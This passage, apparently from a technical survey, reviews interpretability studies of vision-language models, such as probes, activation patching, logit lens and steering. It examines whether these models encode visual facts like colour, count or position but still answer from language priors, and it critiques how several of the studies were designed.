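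The final margin compares only two words, so a positive margin also doesn't mean that the model answers "blue". A third word may score higher than both colours. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-NeXT, the image answer ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary, so another word must often have come first, perhaps the start of a full sentence. InternVL2-8B had a positive margin for 58% of the 493 images, but its accuracy before any intervention was 83.6% in a later experiment on 293 of them, a gap too large to be explained by a random choice of images.

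### Comparing failures with successes

If the errors came from poor perception, the hidden states should register the blue less strongly when the model fails. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the blue banana and on an ordinary yellow one, and measured the distance between the states:

$$d^{\ell} = \lVert h^{\ell}(\text{blue}) - h^{\ell}(\text{yellow}) \rVert$$

They compared the distances at 75% of the way to the crossover layer. Across the ten models, the average distance for successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for failures, and in six models the difference was not significant. In three of the other four, failures had the larger distance. In the fourth, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the distance was 20% larger for successes, but the model failed on only 33 images.

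Linear probes gave a similar result. At about 10% depth, they reached an area under the ROC curve above 0.86 in all seven smaller models. Their average confidence was about the same whether or not the model went on to follow the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, it was 0.653 for successes and 0.650 for failures.

Across the seven models, the share of images on which a model succeeded had a rank correlation of 0.198 with distance and 0.847 with the average final margin. The researchers conclude that the models see well but have difficulty acting on what they see.

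The distance measure can't support that conclusion by itself, because two states can differ without either one representing the colour correctly. Suppose the yellow banana's state is $(0, 0)$, where the first entry records blueness and the second records how odd the picture is. A model that registers the blue might have the state $(3, 0)$ for the blue banana, and one that registers only the oddness might have $(0, 3)$. Both states are at distance 3 from the yellow banana's, but only the blueness entry could help the model answer "blue".

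The probes only partly fix this. In their limitations section, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues recommend training probes on specific attribute labels, to rule out that the states encode something merely correlated with the colour. This suggests that their own probes may have separated edited images from ordinary ones, which a probe could do by detecting traces of the editing, without identifying a colour.

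The comparison between models is even weaker evidence. Multiplying all of a model's states by ten would multiply the distances by ten without adding any information, and the distances vary widely, from 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT to 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus. A low correlation between these distances and success therefore means little. The high correlation between the final margin and success is close to true by definition, because a model "succeeds" on an image when its final margin is positive, and models with larger average margins tend to have more positive ones. Comparing successes and failures within each model avoids both problems and gives better evidence.

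### Replacing and steering the states

To test whether the states affect the answer, the researchers saved the states from the run on the ordinary banana at a layer shortly before the average crossover and put them into the run on the blue one. They did this with 100 colour images in each of nine models.

| Positions replaced | Answers that changed from the image's to the prior's |
|---|---|
| All | 60–84% |
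| Image positions only | 51–84% |
| Text positions only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

Replacing every position is the least informative of these tests. It removes all information about the blue banana at that layer, so the later layers do the same computation as they would for a yellow one, and "yellow" is the correct answer. This also explains why no answer changed in the other direction, a result that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues present as a finding.

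In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing only the image-position states at layer 12 of 32 usually made the answer follow the new states, even though the question and last positions kept theirs from the blue banana. The later layers therefore still take the colour from the patches, which fits the finding by Kaduri and colleagues that layers 4 to 20 carry most of the image information in this model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing only the image positions had 70% of the full effect, so some of the colour information may already have reached the text positions.

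These experiments mostly turn correct answers into wrong ones. They locate the colour information that the model uses when it succeeds, but they don't explain why it answers "yellow" when the banana is blue.

The researchers used steering to try to correct the failures directly. They averaged the model's states for edited images and for ordinary images in a training set, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to every position during a new run. They also tried adjusting individual features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few active features. The largest gain was 3.8 percentage points, in InternVL2-8B, where answers improved on 14 of the 293 test images and got worse on 3. That figure comes from the best of the five layers they tried, so it probably overstates the gain slightly.

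Finding the crossover layer also didn't identify the best layer to steer. InternVL2-8B did best with steering at layer 3, while steering at the layer the researchers identify as its crossover added at most 0.3 points. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that an intervention has to come before the model settles on an answer.

### Reading the true count

A better test of perception would require a probe to name the correct answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, did this with counting. They used pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked how many legs the animal had. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the normal count for the edited picture too.

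Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, at each layer to predict a count from 1 to 9 from the state at the last position. They took the training images from a separate counting dataset and used only the 20,000 or so that the model had counted correctly. The probes therefore couldn't learn to recognise edited ostriches, and had to apply what they had learned about counting to new images.

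For each edited image where Qwen2.5-VL followed the prior, the researchers looked for an intermediate layer where the probe gave the true count a probability above 50%, considering only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out images. They found one in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In those cases, later layers favoured the usual count.

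This is stronger evidence than a distance between states, because the probe identifies "three" and not just a difference from "two". The criterion is lenient, since the true count has to win at only one of several layers, yet in half of the smaller model's failures it didn't win at any of them. Some of those may be failures of perception, but the count could also have been present at the patches or in a form the probe couldn't read. So arbitration failure looks like a common explanation, but not the only one.

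Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, found signs that perception matters too. They asked models to fill a gap in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", where the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball. They selected examples where the model gave a wrong word without the image, then compared cases where it kept that word after seeing the image with cases where it corrected itself. They also asked simple questions about the scene. In cases where the model kept the wrong word, four models scored on average 9.8 points lower on questions such as whether anyone was playing soccer, and 10.7 points lower on questions such as who was playing what.

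The gap was much larger, at 33.7 points, for questions that suggested a false relationship, such as "Are the women playing volleyball?" But those questions invite the same biased answer as the caption, so they don't test perception separately. When a model answered all the questions about the scene correctly, it also completed the caption correctly in 90% to 98% of cases. On this task, then, models that saw the scene correctly seldom chose the wrong word.

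Ordinary benchmarks can hide a model's reliance on a prior because the expected answer is usually right. Zhou and colleagues looked for this reliance by blurring images in seven steps until outlines were unrecognisable. On RePOPE, a corrected version of a test for whether an object is present, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't see the object would produce nearly the same figures, since "no" is the right answer to many of the questions. The blur test therefore shows that a model can still answer correctly without a usable image, but not that it ignored the clear image.

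### Where the edit and the prior take effect

Zhou and colleagues also asked at which layer a change in the image begins to affect the answer. For each pair $p$, they calculated how much the third leg moved the probe towards the true count at layer $\ell$, and how much it moved the model's own output:

$$u_{p,\ell} = s_{p,\ell}^{\text{edited}} - s_{p,\ell}^{\text{normal}}, \qquad M_p = t_p^{\text{edited}} - t_p^{\text{normal}}$$

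Here $s$ is the probe's score for the true count minus its score for the usual count, and $t$ is the same difference in the model's output. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, an increase of one standard deviation in $u$ went with an increase in $M$ of 0.123 for layers 12 to 23 (counting from 0) and 0.876 for layers 24 to 35. Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because the last state determines the output, so a good probe there should track it, and the probes were still inaccurate in some of the earlier layers.

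An intervention gives clearer evidence. Zhou and colleagues took the state at the last position from the run on the three-legged ostrich and put it into the run on the normal one. In the early and middle layers, this hardly changed the margin in favour of "three". The margin rose by 0.067 when they replaced the state after layer 26, and by 0.223 after layer 27. Replacing it after the last layer raised the margin by 0.301, the full effect of the edit, because the output then comes entirely from the edited image. About three quarters of the effect was therefore in place by layer 27, at 78% depth. So replacing the state at the last position can affect the output late in the model, even though it did almost nothing shortly before the crossover in the colour experiment.

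The full effect of adding a visible leg is itself very small. An increase of 0.301 multiplies the model's odds of "three" against "two" by only 1.35.

Within layer 27, attention accounted for the whole jump (+0.160), and the feed-forward network contributed nothing measurable (−0.003). This suggests that the last position collects the relevant information from other positions at that layer. A count that a probe reads at the last position in an earlier layer may have little effect because the model later gets the information it uses from other positions.

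Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, attribute the problem to the feed-forward networks instead. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object is present, and applied the logit lens before and after each component to measure how far that component moved the scores towards the correct answer. They analysed 50 examples, and the model got only 10 of them wrong.

| Component | 40 correct answers | 10 wrong answers |
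|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward, layers 16–22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers visual evidence, while feed-forward layers 16 to 22 (50% to 69% depth) inject the language prior. But those layers also gave the strongest push towards the right answer in the 40 correct cases. Subtracting their contribution from the feed-forward total shows that the other feed-forward layers pushed towards the wrong answer by 6.7 in the correct cases, and towards the right one by 1.5 in the wrong cases. A simpler description fits these numbers, in which layers 16 to 22 strengthen whichever answer the model is about to give. Calling that push a language prior would require further evidence, such as a similar push when the image is absent.

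The claim doesn't necessarily conflict with the jump in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-VL. Zhou and colleagues located the effect of editing the image by measuring the difference between two images. If a feed-forward network favoured "two" equally for both, that prior would cancel out, so their experiment could easily miss it.

Guo and colleagues used their analysis to weaken the feed-forward update:

$$h^{\ell} = \tilde{h}^{\ell} + (1-\alpha)\,f^{\ell}$$

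where $\tilde{h}^{\ell}$ is the state after attention and $f^{\ell}$ is the feed-forward output. They tuned the layer and $\alpha$ for each kind of task, from 0.02 on a general benchmark to 1.0 for captions, which switches the network off at the chosen layer. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 63.4% to 49.2% in InstructBLIP but only from 49.8% to 46.6% in LLaVA-1.5. Among newer models, it fell slightly in Qwen3-VL-8B, stayed the same in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and rose from 29.2% to 31.0% in InternVL3-8B. If these layers were the main source of the prior, one would expect weakening them to help more consistently.

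### Correcting the answer

Attempts to use earlier layers to improve answers go back to *DoLa* (2023), a method for text models. As *HTDC* (2026) describes it, DoLa contrasts the scores from a late layer with those from an early one to bring out more reliable knowledge. DeCo, which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *MLLM can see?* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), instead adds an earlier layer's scores to the final ones. It takes the most likely words at the last layer and picks the layer between 20 and 28 (of 32) where one of them reaches its highest probability. That layer's scores get more weight if the layer is confident. In LLaVA-1.5, DeCo reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 45.0% to 37.8%, while DoLa raised it to 47.8%. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) lists successors that use uncertainty to choose layers or extrapolate beyond the last one. Later tests have been less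 encouraging. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, none of the training-free methods, including two that draw on several layers, beat ordinary decoding on InternVL3-8B's captions. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues examined three methods that contrast the normal output with one from a degraded run. They found that most of the improvement in captions came from a rule that excludes unlikely words and so makes sampling almost greedy. They didn't test DoLa or DeCo, so the result may not apply to those methods. *CONCOR* (November 2026), a benchmark, also found large differences in reliability between contrastive methods.

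Putting worked examples in the prompt can help much more. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put 16 before each question, half of them with unusual images where possible. The tasks covered counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations. Accuracy on images that contradicted the prior rose by 27.2 percentage points in the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 in the 32-billion-parameter version. On ordinary images it changed by +2.9 and −1.6 points. The examples didn't alter the models' weights, so the larger models must already have been able to extract much of the visual information they needed.

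The examples may also have worked by priming the model for strange pictures. In the counting task, accuracy on normal animals fell by 6 to 7 points, which is consistent with the model becoming less likely to answer with the usual number of legs.

A second experiment used no examples. The researchers decoded the patches with LatentLens and hid those that decoded to the object's identity, such as "peacock" when the question was about the peacock's legs. In Qwen3-VL-32B, this raised accuracy by 14.2 points on counting and 15.0 on colour, and it beat hiding the same number of random patches on all five tasks. This is some of the best evidence that the words decoded from patches can matter to an answer, although hiding a patch removes everything it contains, not just the decoded word.

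Examples helped less when the model lacked the visual skill itself. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs. When the model had to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior about animals could interfere, the examples improved some counts and worsened others, such as 10 and 15.

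## Whether the model uses what can be read from it

A probe can sometimes recover the correct number of legs in an image from a model's intermediate layers even when the model answers wrongly, but the model may never use that information. Some researchers count how many errors occur even though a probe can read the evidence. Others change the internal state that the probe reads and check whether the answer changes.

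### Tasks the encoder can solve and the full model fails

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models with the vision encoders inside them. Each model paired one of four encoders with the language model Vicuna. Training had left the encoders unchanged, so any loss relative to the encoder alone must arise after the encoder.

In one task, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and four dots labelled A to D mark points in a second photograph of the same scene, taken in different light or from another angle. The full model has to choose the letter of the matching point. To test the encoder alone, the researchers picked the option whose encoder vector had the highest cosine similarity to the vector at the point marked in the first photograph. The table gives the accuracy for DINOv2.

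| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across two views | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Choose the nearer of two objects | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Choose the picture in the same art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
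| Find the odd object among three or four | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

Guessing would score 25% on the three matching tasks and 50% on depth and art style. The full model scored close to its blank-image score on most tasks, and worse than guessing on all three matching tasks. It also chose the answer letters in similar proportions with and without an image. Fu and colleagues found the same kind of drop in QwenVL, Phi-3-V and InternVL.

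Fu and colleagues then applied the test they had used on the encoder to the patch states in the connector and in every layer of the language model. The patch states mostly stayed good enough to solve the tasks. With DINOv2 as the encoder, accuracy on art style and on matching functions fell sharply at the last layer, which they attribute to the model's switch to producing language. That drop can't explain the wrong answers, because no later computation uses the patches' last-layer states.

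On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector. It also reduced the model's preference for certain answer letters. On the matching task with two views, the total variation distance between the letter frequencies in the model's answers and those in the correct answers fell from 0.494 to 0.121, where 0 means the frequencies are identical. Fine-tuning only the connector lowered it to 0.364. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck.

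However, the comparison somewhat favors the encoder. The researchers specify which points to compare and how, while the full model has to find the dots, read their letters and work out a method. The features are clearly sufficient for the task, but the model may have access to them and still fail because it can't compare the points.

A model can fail in this way even when it has read every fact correctly. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* asked models to choose three of eight cards that together stayed within cost and weight budgets and met several other conditions. Gemma 3 27B read every fact correctly from single cards, but only 19.75% of its choices met all the conditions, and only 33.50% did when it received the facts as text. Finding the cards was not the main obstacle, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B returned the right ones 97.50% of the time when the prompt described them, but made valid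 choices only 12.25% of the time on the original task.

### Estimating how many errors had the evidence encoded

Naming the colour of a car requires much less calculation, so it is a cleaner test of whether a model uses what it encodes. *Encoded but Unused* tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about one object's colour, material or shape, with the possible answers listed in the prompt. The 6,074 photographs came from a dataset in which people had marked each object's region and attributes.

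The paper's method, VELens, applies the logit lens to the patches in the object's region. It doesn't require the right answer to be the top word in the whole vocabulary, only to rank above its rivals. For patch $i$ at layer $\ell$, the score is

$$s_i^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u\in T^-}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{rank}_i^{\ell}(u) > \min_{v\in T^+}\mathrm{rank}_i^{\ell}(v)\right]$$

where $T^+$ contains the forms of the correct answer, such as "yellow" and "Yellow", and $T^-$ contains the forms of the other options. Rank 1 is the best. With eleven colours and four forms of each, "yellow" has 40 competing tokens. If its best form ranks above 36 of them, the score is 0.9, even if "car" and a thousand other words rank higher still.

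VELens averages this score over the object's patches at each layer. A logistic regression then uses the layer scores to predict whether the patches contain evidence for the attribute. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and the combined test requires both probes to find evidence. The best version of the object probe uses attention from the object's name in the question to the object's region in the image. The combined test reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 in LLaVA and 0.91 in Qwen. Comparing the correct word with its rivals helps a great deal. For colour in LLaVA, the rank-based probe scored 0.97, while the internal confidence measure of Jiang and colleagues, which uses only the probability of the correct word, scored 0.79.

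VELens detected the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The researchers call these cases utilisation failures because the model had the evidence and still answered wrongly.

Since the probe makes mistakes, they also derived bounds on the true share, $\mu$. They made one copy of each image with noise over the object and another with everything except the object blurred. Let $D$ be the share of errors in which the probe detects evidence in the original image, and $D_-$ and $D_+$ the shares for the noisy and blurred copies. Then

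$$1-\frac{1-D}{1-D_-}\ \le\ \mu\ \le\ \frac{D}{D_+}$$

Suppose there are 100 errors, and the probe detects evidence in 80 originals, 40 noisy copies and 90 blurred copies. The lower bound is $1 - 20/60$, or 67%, and the upper bound is $80/90$, or 89%. For the lower bound, the probe detects no evidence in 20 of the originals. If it rejects at least 60% of the images that lack evidence, then at most $20/0.6$, or about 33, of the originals lack it, and at least 67 contain it.

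The real lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound is less useful because blurring the surroundings hardly changed how often the probe detected evidence.

The lower bound depends on the assumption that the probe rejects original images that lack evidence at least as often as noisy copies. LLaVA's bound implies a rejection rate of about 69% for the noisy copies. The noise was moderate and left the objects recognisable, so some evidence probably remained in the copies, which makes the assumption more plausible.

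But noisy patches may be easy to reject because the probe never saw any in training. Clear photographs can mislead it in other ways. For patches showing a fridge, the probe might rank "metal" highly because fridges are usually metal, even if the model encoded nothing about this fridge's surface. If the probe rejected only half of the originals without evidence, the lower bound would fall to 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. The claim that most errors are utilisation failures is therefore safer for LLaVA than for Qwen.

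Another problem is that the researchers merged the dataset's labels to get short lists of options, so that beige counts as white, silver as gray and octagonal as triangular. A model that answers "round" for a stop sign is therefore marked wrong. The probe learned from the merged labels and may well detect "triangular", in which case the error would count as unused evidence, even though the model may have represented the sign accurately. It isn't clear how many errors are of this kind, but LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong, which is a lot for choosing a colour, material or shape from a list.

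The verdict also considers only the evidence for the correct answer. A probe may find evidence for "white" on a pale car, but if the model answered "gray", the probe would perhaps find evidence for that too. A stricter criterion would count an error only when the evidence for the correct answer is stronger than the evidence for the wrong one.

To check their diagnosis, the researchers increased attention to the object by adding 2 to the attention scores from the question's tokens to the object's patches at every layer and head. This multiplies the corresponding weights by about 7.4 before they are rescaled to sum to one. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors where VELens had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

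We would expect this difference if the diagnosis is right, but it could also arise because VELens tends to find evidence for large, clear objects, and errors about these may be easier to correct by any method. Three quarters of the errors for which it found evidence remained, so too little attention to the object explains only some of them.

Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved the accuracy of models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without needing anyone to mark the object. Their method uses the model's own attention in deep layers to find the relevant region, then highlights it.

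### The right answer at a middle layer

Unlike *Encoded but Unused*, which reads the patches, *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, October 2026) reads the last position. Zhang examined 200 errors by each of three models on POPE questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and counted an error as a hit if the logit lens returned the correct answer as its top word at any layer in a chosen range.

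| Model | Layers searched | Errors with a hit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12–24 of 32 | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10–21 of 28 | 91.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6–26 of 28 | 68.5% |

This criterion is lenient for a yes-or-no question. If the lens returned "yes" or "no" at random, searching three independent layers would give a hit rate of 87.5%, and the search covers 12 to 21 layers. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, but a high hit rate is still weak evidence that the model had computed the right answer.

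The kinds of error give a stronger reason for doubt. In LLaVA, 148 of the 200 errors were wrong "no" answers with a hit, and the other 52 were wrong "yes" answers. The overall rate of 74.5% corresponds to 149 hits, so only about one of those 52 had "no" as the top word at any of the 13 layers. The lens found the correct answer when it was "yes" but almost never when it was "no". A lens that returned "yes" at some middle layer for every image, with or without a chair, would produce these numbers. Ruling this out would require knowing how often "yes" appears at the same layers when there is no chair and the model correctly answers "no".

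Zhang reports the same asymmetry in all three models, with hits in fewer than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. But the paper's counts imply hits in 18 of 42 of these answers for Qwen and 16 of 116 for InternVL3, so the pattern is clear only in LLaVA.

One of Zhang's attempts to correct the errors fits this simpler explanation. Adding the lens's scores from layer 12 to LLaVA's final scores corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers with a hit, 6 of 7 wrong "no" answers without one, and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. If layer 12 favours "yes" whatever the image shows, the correction pushes every answer towards "yes". It would then also make many correct "no" answers wrong, and Zhang acknowledges that applying a single correction to the whole benchmark doesn't raise accuracy.

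### Copying one state at a time

Zhang's main conclusion is that the models don't use the answer found at the middle layers. Zhang tested this with activation patching. Each test paired a question the model had answered wrongly (the receiver) with one it had answered correctly (the donor). Zhang copied the donor's state into the receiver's run at one layer and position, then checked whether the receiver's answer became correct. This never happened in 50 pairs for LLaVA or 44 for Qwen. In InternVL3, the best layer and position corrected one answer in 50.

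Every donor had the opposite correct answer to the receiver. Suppose the receiver's photograph contains a chair and the model wrongly answers "no". The donor must then be a case where the model correctly answered "no", so its state at the last position favours the answer the receiver already gives. There is no reason to expect copying this state to change the receiver's answer to "yes".

This problem is serious because it occurs even in the last layer at the last position, the one place where the state is certain to affect the answer. Copying the donor's state there would make the receiver answer "no", so the test would record no flip.

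The appendix confirms this reading of the protocol. It defines a flip as a change to the receiver's correct answer and requires the donor and receiver to have different correct answers. Zhang's reason is that a donor with the same correct answer could simply transfer its own "yes", which would not show that the receiver's evidence mattered. The concern is fair, but when there are only two possible answers, a donor with a different correct answer can't help produce a flip. Questions with more possible answers, such as those about colour, avoid both problems.

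The choice of positions weakens the test further. Zhang tried copying the state at the first token of the prompt, the last visual token and the last position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its state is identical in both runs, and copying it changes nothing. The last visual token is one of hundreds and may cover only a corner of the background. By contrast, when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the states at every position, 60% to 84% of answers changed.

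Zhang also patched individual attention heads and reports that none of 12,600 attempts on Qwen produced a flip. But the stated numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800, and the appendix gives a maximum of one flip in 50 even though Zhang claims zero everywhere. Whatever the correct count, these tests used the same rule for choosing donors.

The one exception was head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3's 28 layers. Copying its output from the donor at the last position corrected 13 of 50 answers. Zhang repeated the test on another 50 pairs with several controls.

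| What Zhang inserted or replaced | Answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Donor's output for layer 20, head 2 | 16 of 50 |
| Random vector of the same length | 7 of 50 |
| Zero vector | 5 of 50 |
| Donor's output for layer 20, head 3 | 0 of 50 |
| Donor's output for layer 19, head 2 | 3 of 50 |

The effect is probably real, since it is specific to this head and held up on new pairs, but how to interpret it is less clear. The head gives 96% of its attention to its own position, and its output doesn't decode to "yes" or "no". On a yes/no question, the corrected answers are also the opposite of the donor's answer, so the head can't have transferred that answer. Perhaps the head normally contributes to the wrong answer, and replacing its output removes that contribution. The random vector also corrected some answers, and the difference (16 versus 7) is only borderline significant ($p = 0.056$).

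This head shows that the method can detect a component whose disruption reverses an answer. Zhang takes it as proof that the method can detect components that matter, but the method could still miss a layer that passes the answer on unchanged.

### What a convincing test would require

The donor should differ from the receiver only in the fact at issue. Salazar and colleagues came close with questions about left and right. They mirrored the photograph, which changed the correct answer but not the question, the objects or the background. Zhang's donors can differ in both the photograph and the object in the question, so any effect would be hard to interpret.

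Using a different donor changes what the experiment can show. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the image fixed, for example a blue strawberry, and changes only whether the prompt asks for what the image shows or for what is usual. Copying states between these runs locates the components that determine whether the answer follows the image or prior knowledge. It can't show where the model encodes the strawberry's colour, because the image is the same in both runs. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead adds strong noise to all the visual tokens and restores one component at a time. A component whose restoration helps may carry any visual information that affects the answer, not necessarily the fact being studied.

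A test also has to replace all the positions that hold the fact. If 30 patches show a yellow car, changing one leaves 29 that still encode yellow. Salazar and colleagues replaced whole groups of positions at once. In their object-naming task, replacing the question positions did not change the answer. This null result is informative because replacing the image positions did change the answer, which shows that the donor had something to transfer. Zhang's layer-by-layer test had no such positive result.

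Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, inserted directions associated with spatial information into ten models and found that the directions influenced the answer's score only from the middle layers onwards. Even there, the target word's score sometimes rose without making it the top answer, so counting only changed answers would miss some real effects.

*Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that positive results need controls too. The researchers gave four models a screenshot and a question about where something was, along with text that was either irrelevant or named an outdated location. In 66 cases, the model answered correctly with the irrelevant text but chose the outdated location when the text named it. The researchers compared the states at the last position in the two conditions, found 16 directions that captured much of the difference, and partly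 removed the change along those directions in the late layers. This restored 60 of the 66 correct answers.

That result is weaker evidence for the particular directions than it appears, because the edit still restored 59 of 66 when Gong and colleagues shuffled the pairs before computing the directions, so that each state was compared with one from a different screenshot. They traced this to both edits pointing largely the same way. Direction does matter, since an edit of equal size at right angles to the original directions restored only 20. But that is still a substantial effect for an edit that leaves out the supposed cause, and without the comparison it could have been mistaken for a finding.

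Another useful control is a mismatched donor, which supplies states from an unrelated problem. If these states repair an answer as often as states from the right problem, the repair doesn't depend on the fact at issue. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* compares matched and mismatched donors in repairing failed choices of cards. Repairs with clean states worked over a range of layers that varied by model. The paper cautions that this range shows where a repair is possible, not necessarily where the error began.

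A test that meets these requirements could check the claim in *Encoded but Unused* directly. Suppose a traffic light is red, VELens detects "red" at its patches, and the model answers "green". A researcher could recolour the light blue in a copy of the photograph, run the model on the copy, and insert the resulting states of the light's patches into the run on the original, at one or more layers. If the model doesn't use the colour at those patches, the answer and its score should hardly change. When the model answers correctly about a photograph, the same replacement should move the answer towards "blue". Replacing the same number of patches elsewhere should have little effect in either case. Salazar and colleagues' experiments are the closest to this, but they included only pairs of images for which the model had answered correctly both times, so they can't show whether a model ignores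 the evidence when it makes a mistake.

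## Reading an object's position from inside the model

Grounding can also mean tying words to image regions. A model can locate an object by writing its coordinates, either as a point to click on or as the corners of a box. Position is convenient to study because researchers can score both the model's written answer and a probe's prediction in pixels.

### Clicking one patch too low

UI-TARS 1.5 7B operates a computer by looking at screenshots and writing commands such as click(154,154). Clement Neo, who led the earlier study of object patches in LLaVA, tested it with Zheng and other colleagues in *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper. The task was simply to click on a coloured square in a grey image of 476 × 476 pixels. The square exactly filled one of the image's 17 × 17 patches, and the 1,445 images covered every position in five colours.

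The model clicked inside the square in 413 images (28.6%). It clicked one patch too low in 837 (57.9%) and two patches too low in another 76. The abstract gives the failure rate as about 50%, but by these counts it is 71%. A patch is 28 pixels high and the clicks clustered around patch centres, so the average vertical error was at least about 19 pixels.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the state at the special token that opens a box, which the model writes just before the coordinates. Around layer 14 of 28, a probe recovered the square's true position with an average error below 10 pixels, about half the error of the model's own click. Probes trained to predict that click were off by 16 to 20 pixels. With the logit lens, the probability of the digit the model went on to write jumped to near certainty in the last two layers, even when it was the wrong digit.

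In activation patching between two images with the square in different places, the copied state had a strong effect at the box-opening token in layers 21 to 25, and then in the last two layers at the following bracket, where the model predicts the first digit. The researchers suggest that the model works in two stages, storing the coordinates at the box-opening token and retrieving them at the bracket. In their account, the middle layers estimate the position accurately and a later step corrupts the estimate, perhaps because clickable items on real screens tend to sit below the features that mark them.

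The probes support the first half of this account only for very easy images. Each position occurs in five colours, so if the researchers split the images at random, nearly every test position also appeared in the training set. The probes' larger error in predicting the model's own clicks is weak evidence that the state represents the true position better than the clicked one. A probe that read the true position perfectly and always moved it one patch down would still miss the click by about 10 pixels on average, because the model doesn't always make the same mistake. Adding a reading error of up to 10 pixels would account for most of the 16 to 20 pixel error.

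The patching result has a bigger gap, because it measured the first digit after the bracket, which belongs to the horizontal coordinate, while the systematic error is vertical. It shows where information about horizontal position affects the output, but not where the vertical error arises. Repeating the patching for the first digit after the comma would test this more directly.

### When the written box is better than the reading

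In ordinary photographs, the coordinates a model writes can be much more accurate than those read from its internal state with a linear map. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs, each with a description of one object, and asked for the object's bounding box. They fitted a linear map from the state at the last position of the prompt to the box that the model later wrote. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. In the three models with reported figures, the map's box reached an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 85% to 88% for the written box.

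The internal reading is still useful when the written box surrounds the wrong object. In those cases it usually lay partway towards the right one, by roughly a quarter of the distance. Cui and colleagues therefore used the disagreement between the two boxes as a warning:

$$u = 1 - \mathrm{IoU}(r(h), \hat{b})$$

They added $u$ to an existing error detector and sent the most suspicious fifth of the answers for review. The share of wrong-object errors caught rose from 50.5% to 60.7%, but the share of all errors caught hardly changed (51.8% to 52.4%), so adding $u$ mainly changed which errors the detector caught.

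Most of the signal in a model's disagreement score comes from the photograph and its description, because some photographs and descriptions are harder for every model. When Cui and colleagues replaced a model's own score with the average score of the other five models on the same photograph, the average worked about as well. The score's success therefore doesn't mean that each model encodes the right answer internally. A smaller part of the signal does seem specific to the model. When one model answered correctly and another chose the wrong object, the score identified the model that had made the mistake in 60.8% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

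Training can make the same token position much more informative. *Jag* (2026) adapts a model to predict a box directly from the state of the last input token. At the standard overlap threshold, it comes close to a fine-tuned model that writes its coordinates, though the two differ in how precisely they place the box. *LOCUS* (2026) combines the two approaches and reports that the direct prediction usually locates the object, while the written coordinates place its edges. So a model may have a rough location before it starts writing and refine it as it produces each digit.

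The coordinate digits form very late in the model. Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, ranked the 2,560 entries of Qwen3-VL-4B's final state by how much they contributed to these digits. He took the top half and, at one layer at a time, raised any of their values below −0.5 to −0.5. Without this change, the model found about 59% of objects with an IoU of at least 0.5. The change did not lower this share at layer 24 of 36, but lowered it by 3.4 percentage points at layer 32 and by 17.2 at layer 34. At layer 35 it had almost no effect. Changing random entries instead had a much smaller effect at layer 34.

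However, Juanico chose the entries from the final state, and they may do something else in earlier layers. The result shows where these entries help the model write coordinates, but the model could have computed the object's position much earlier in other entries.

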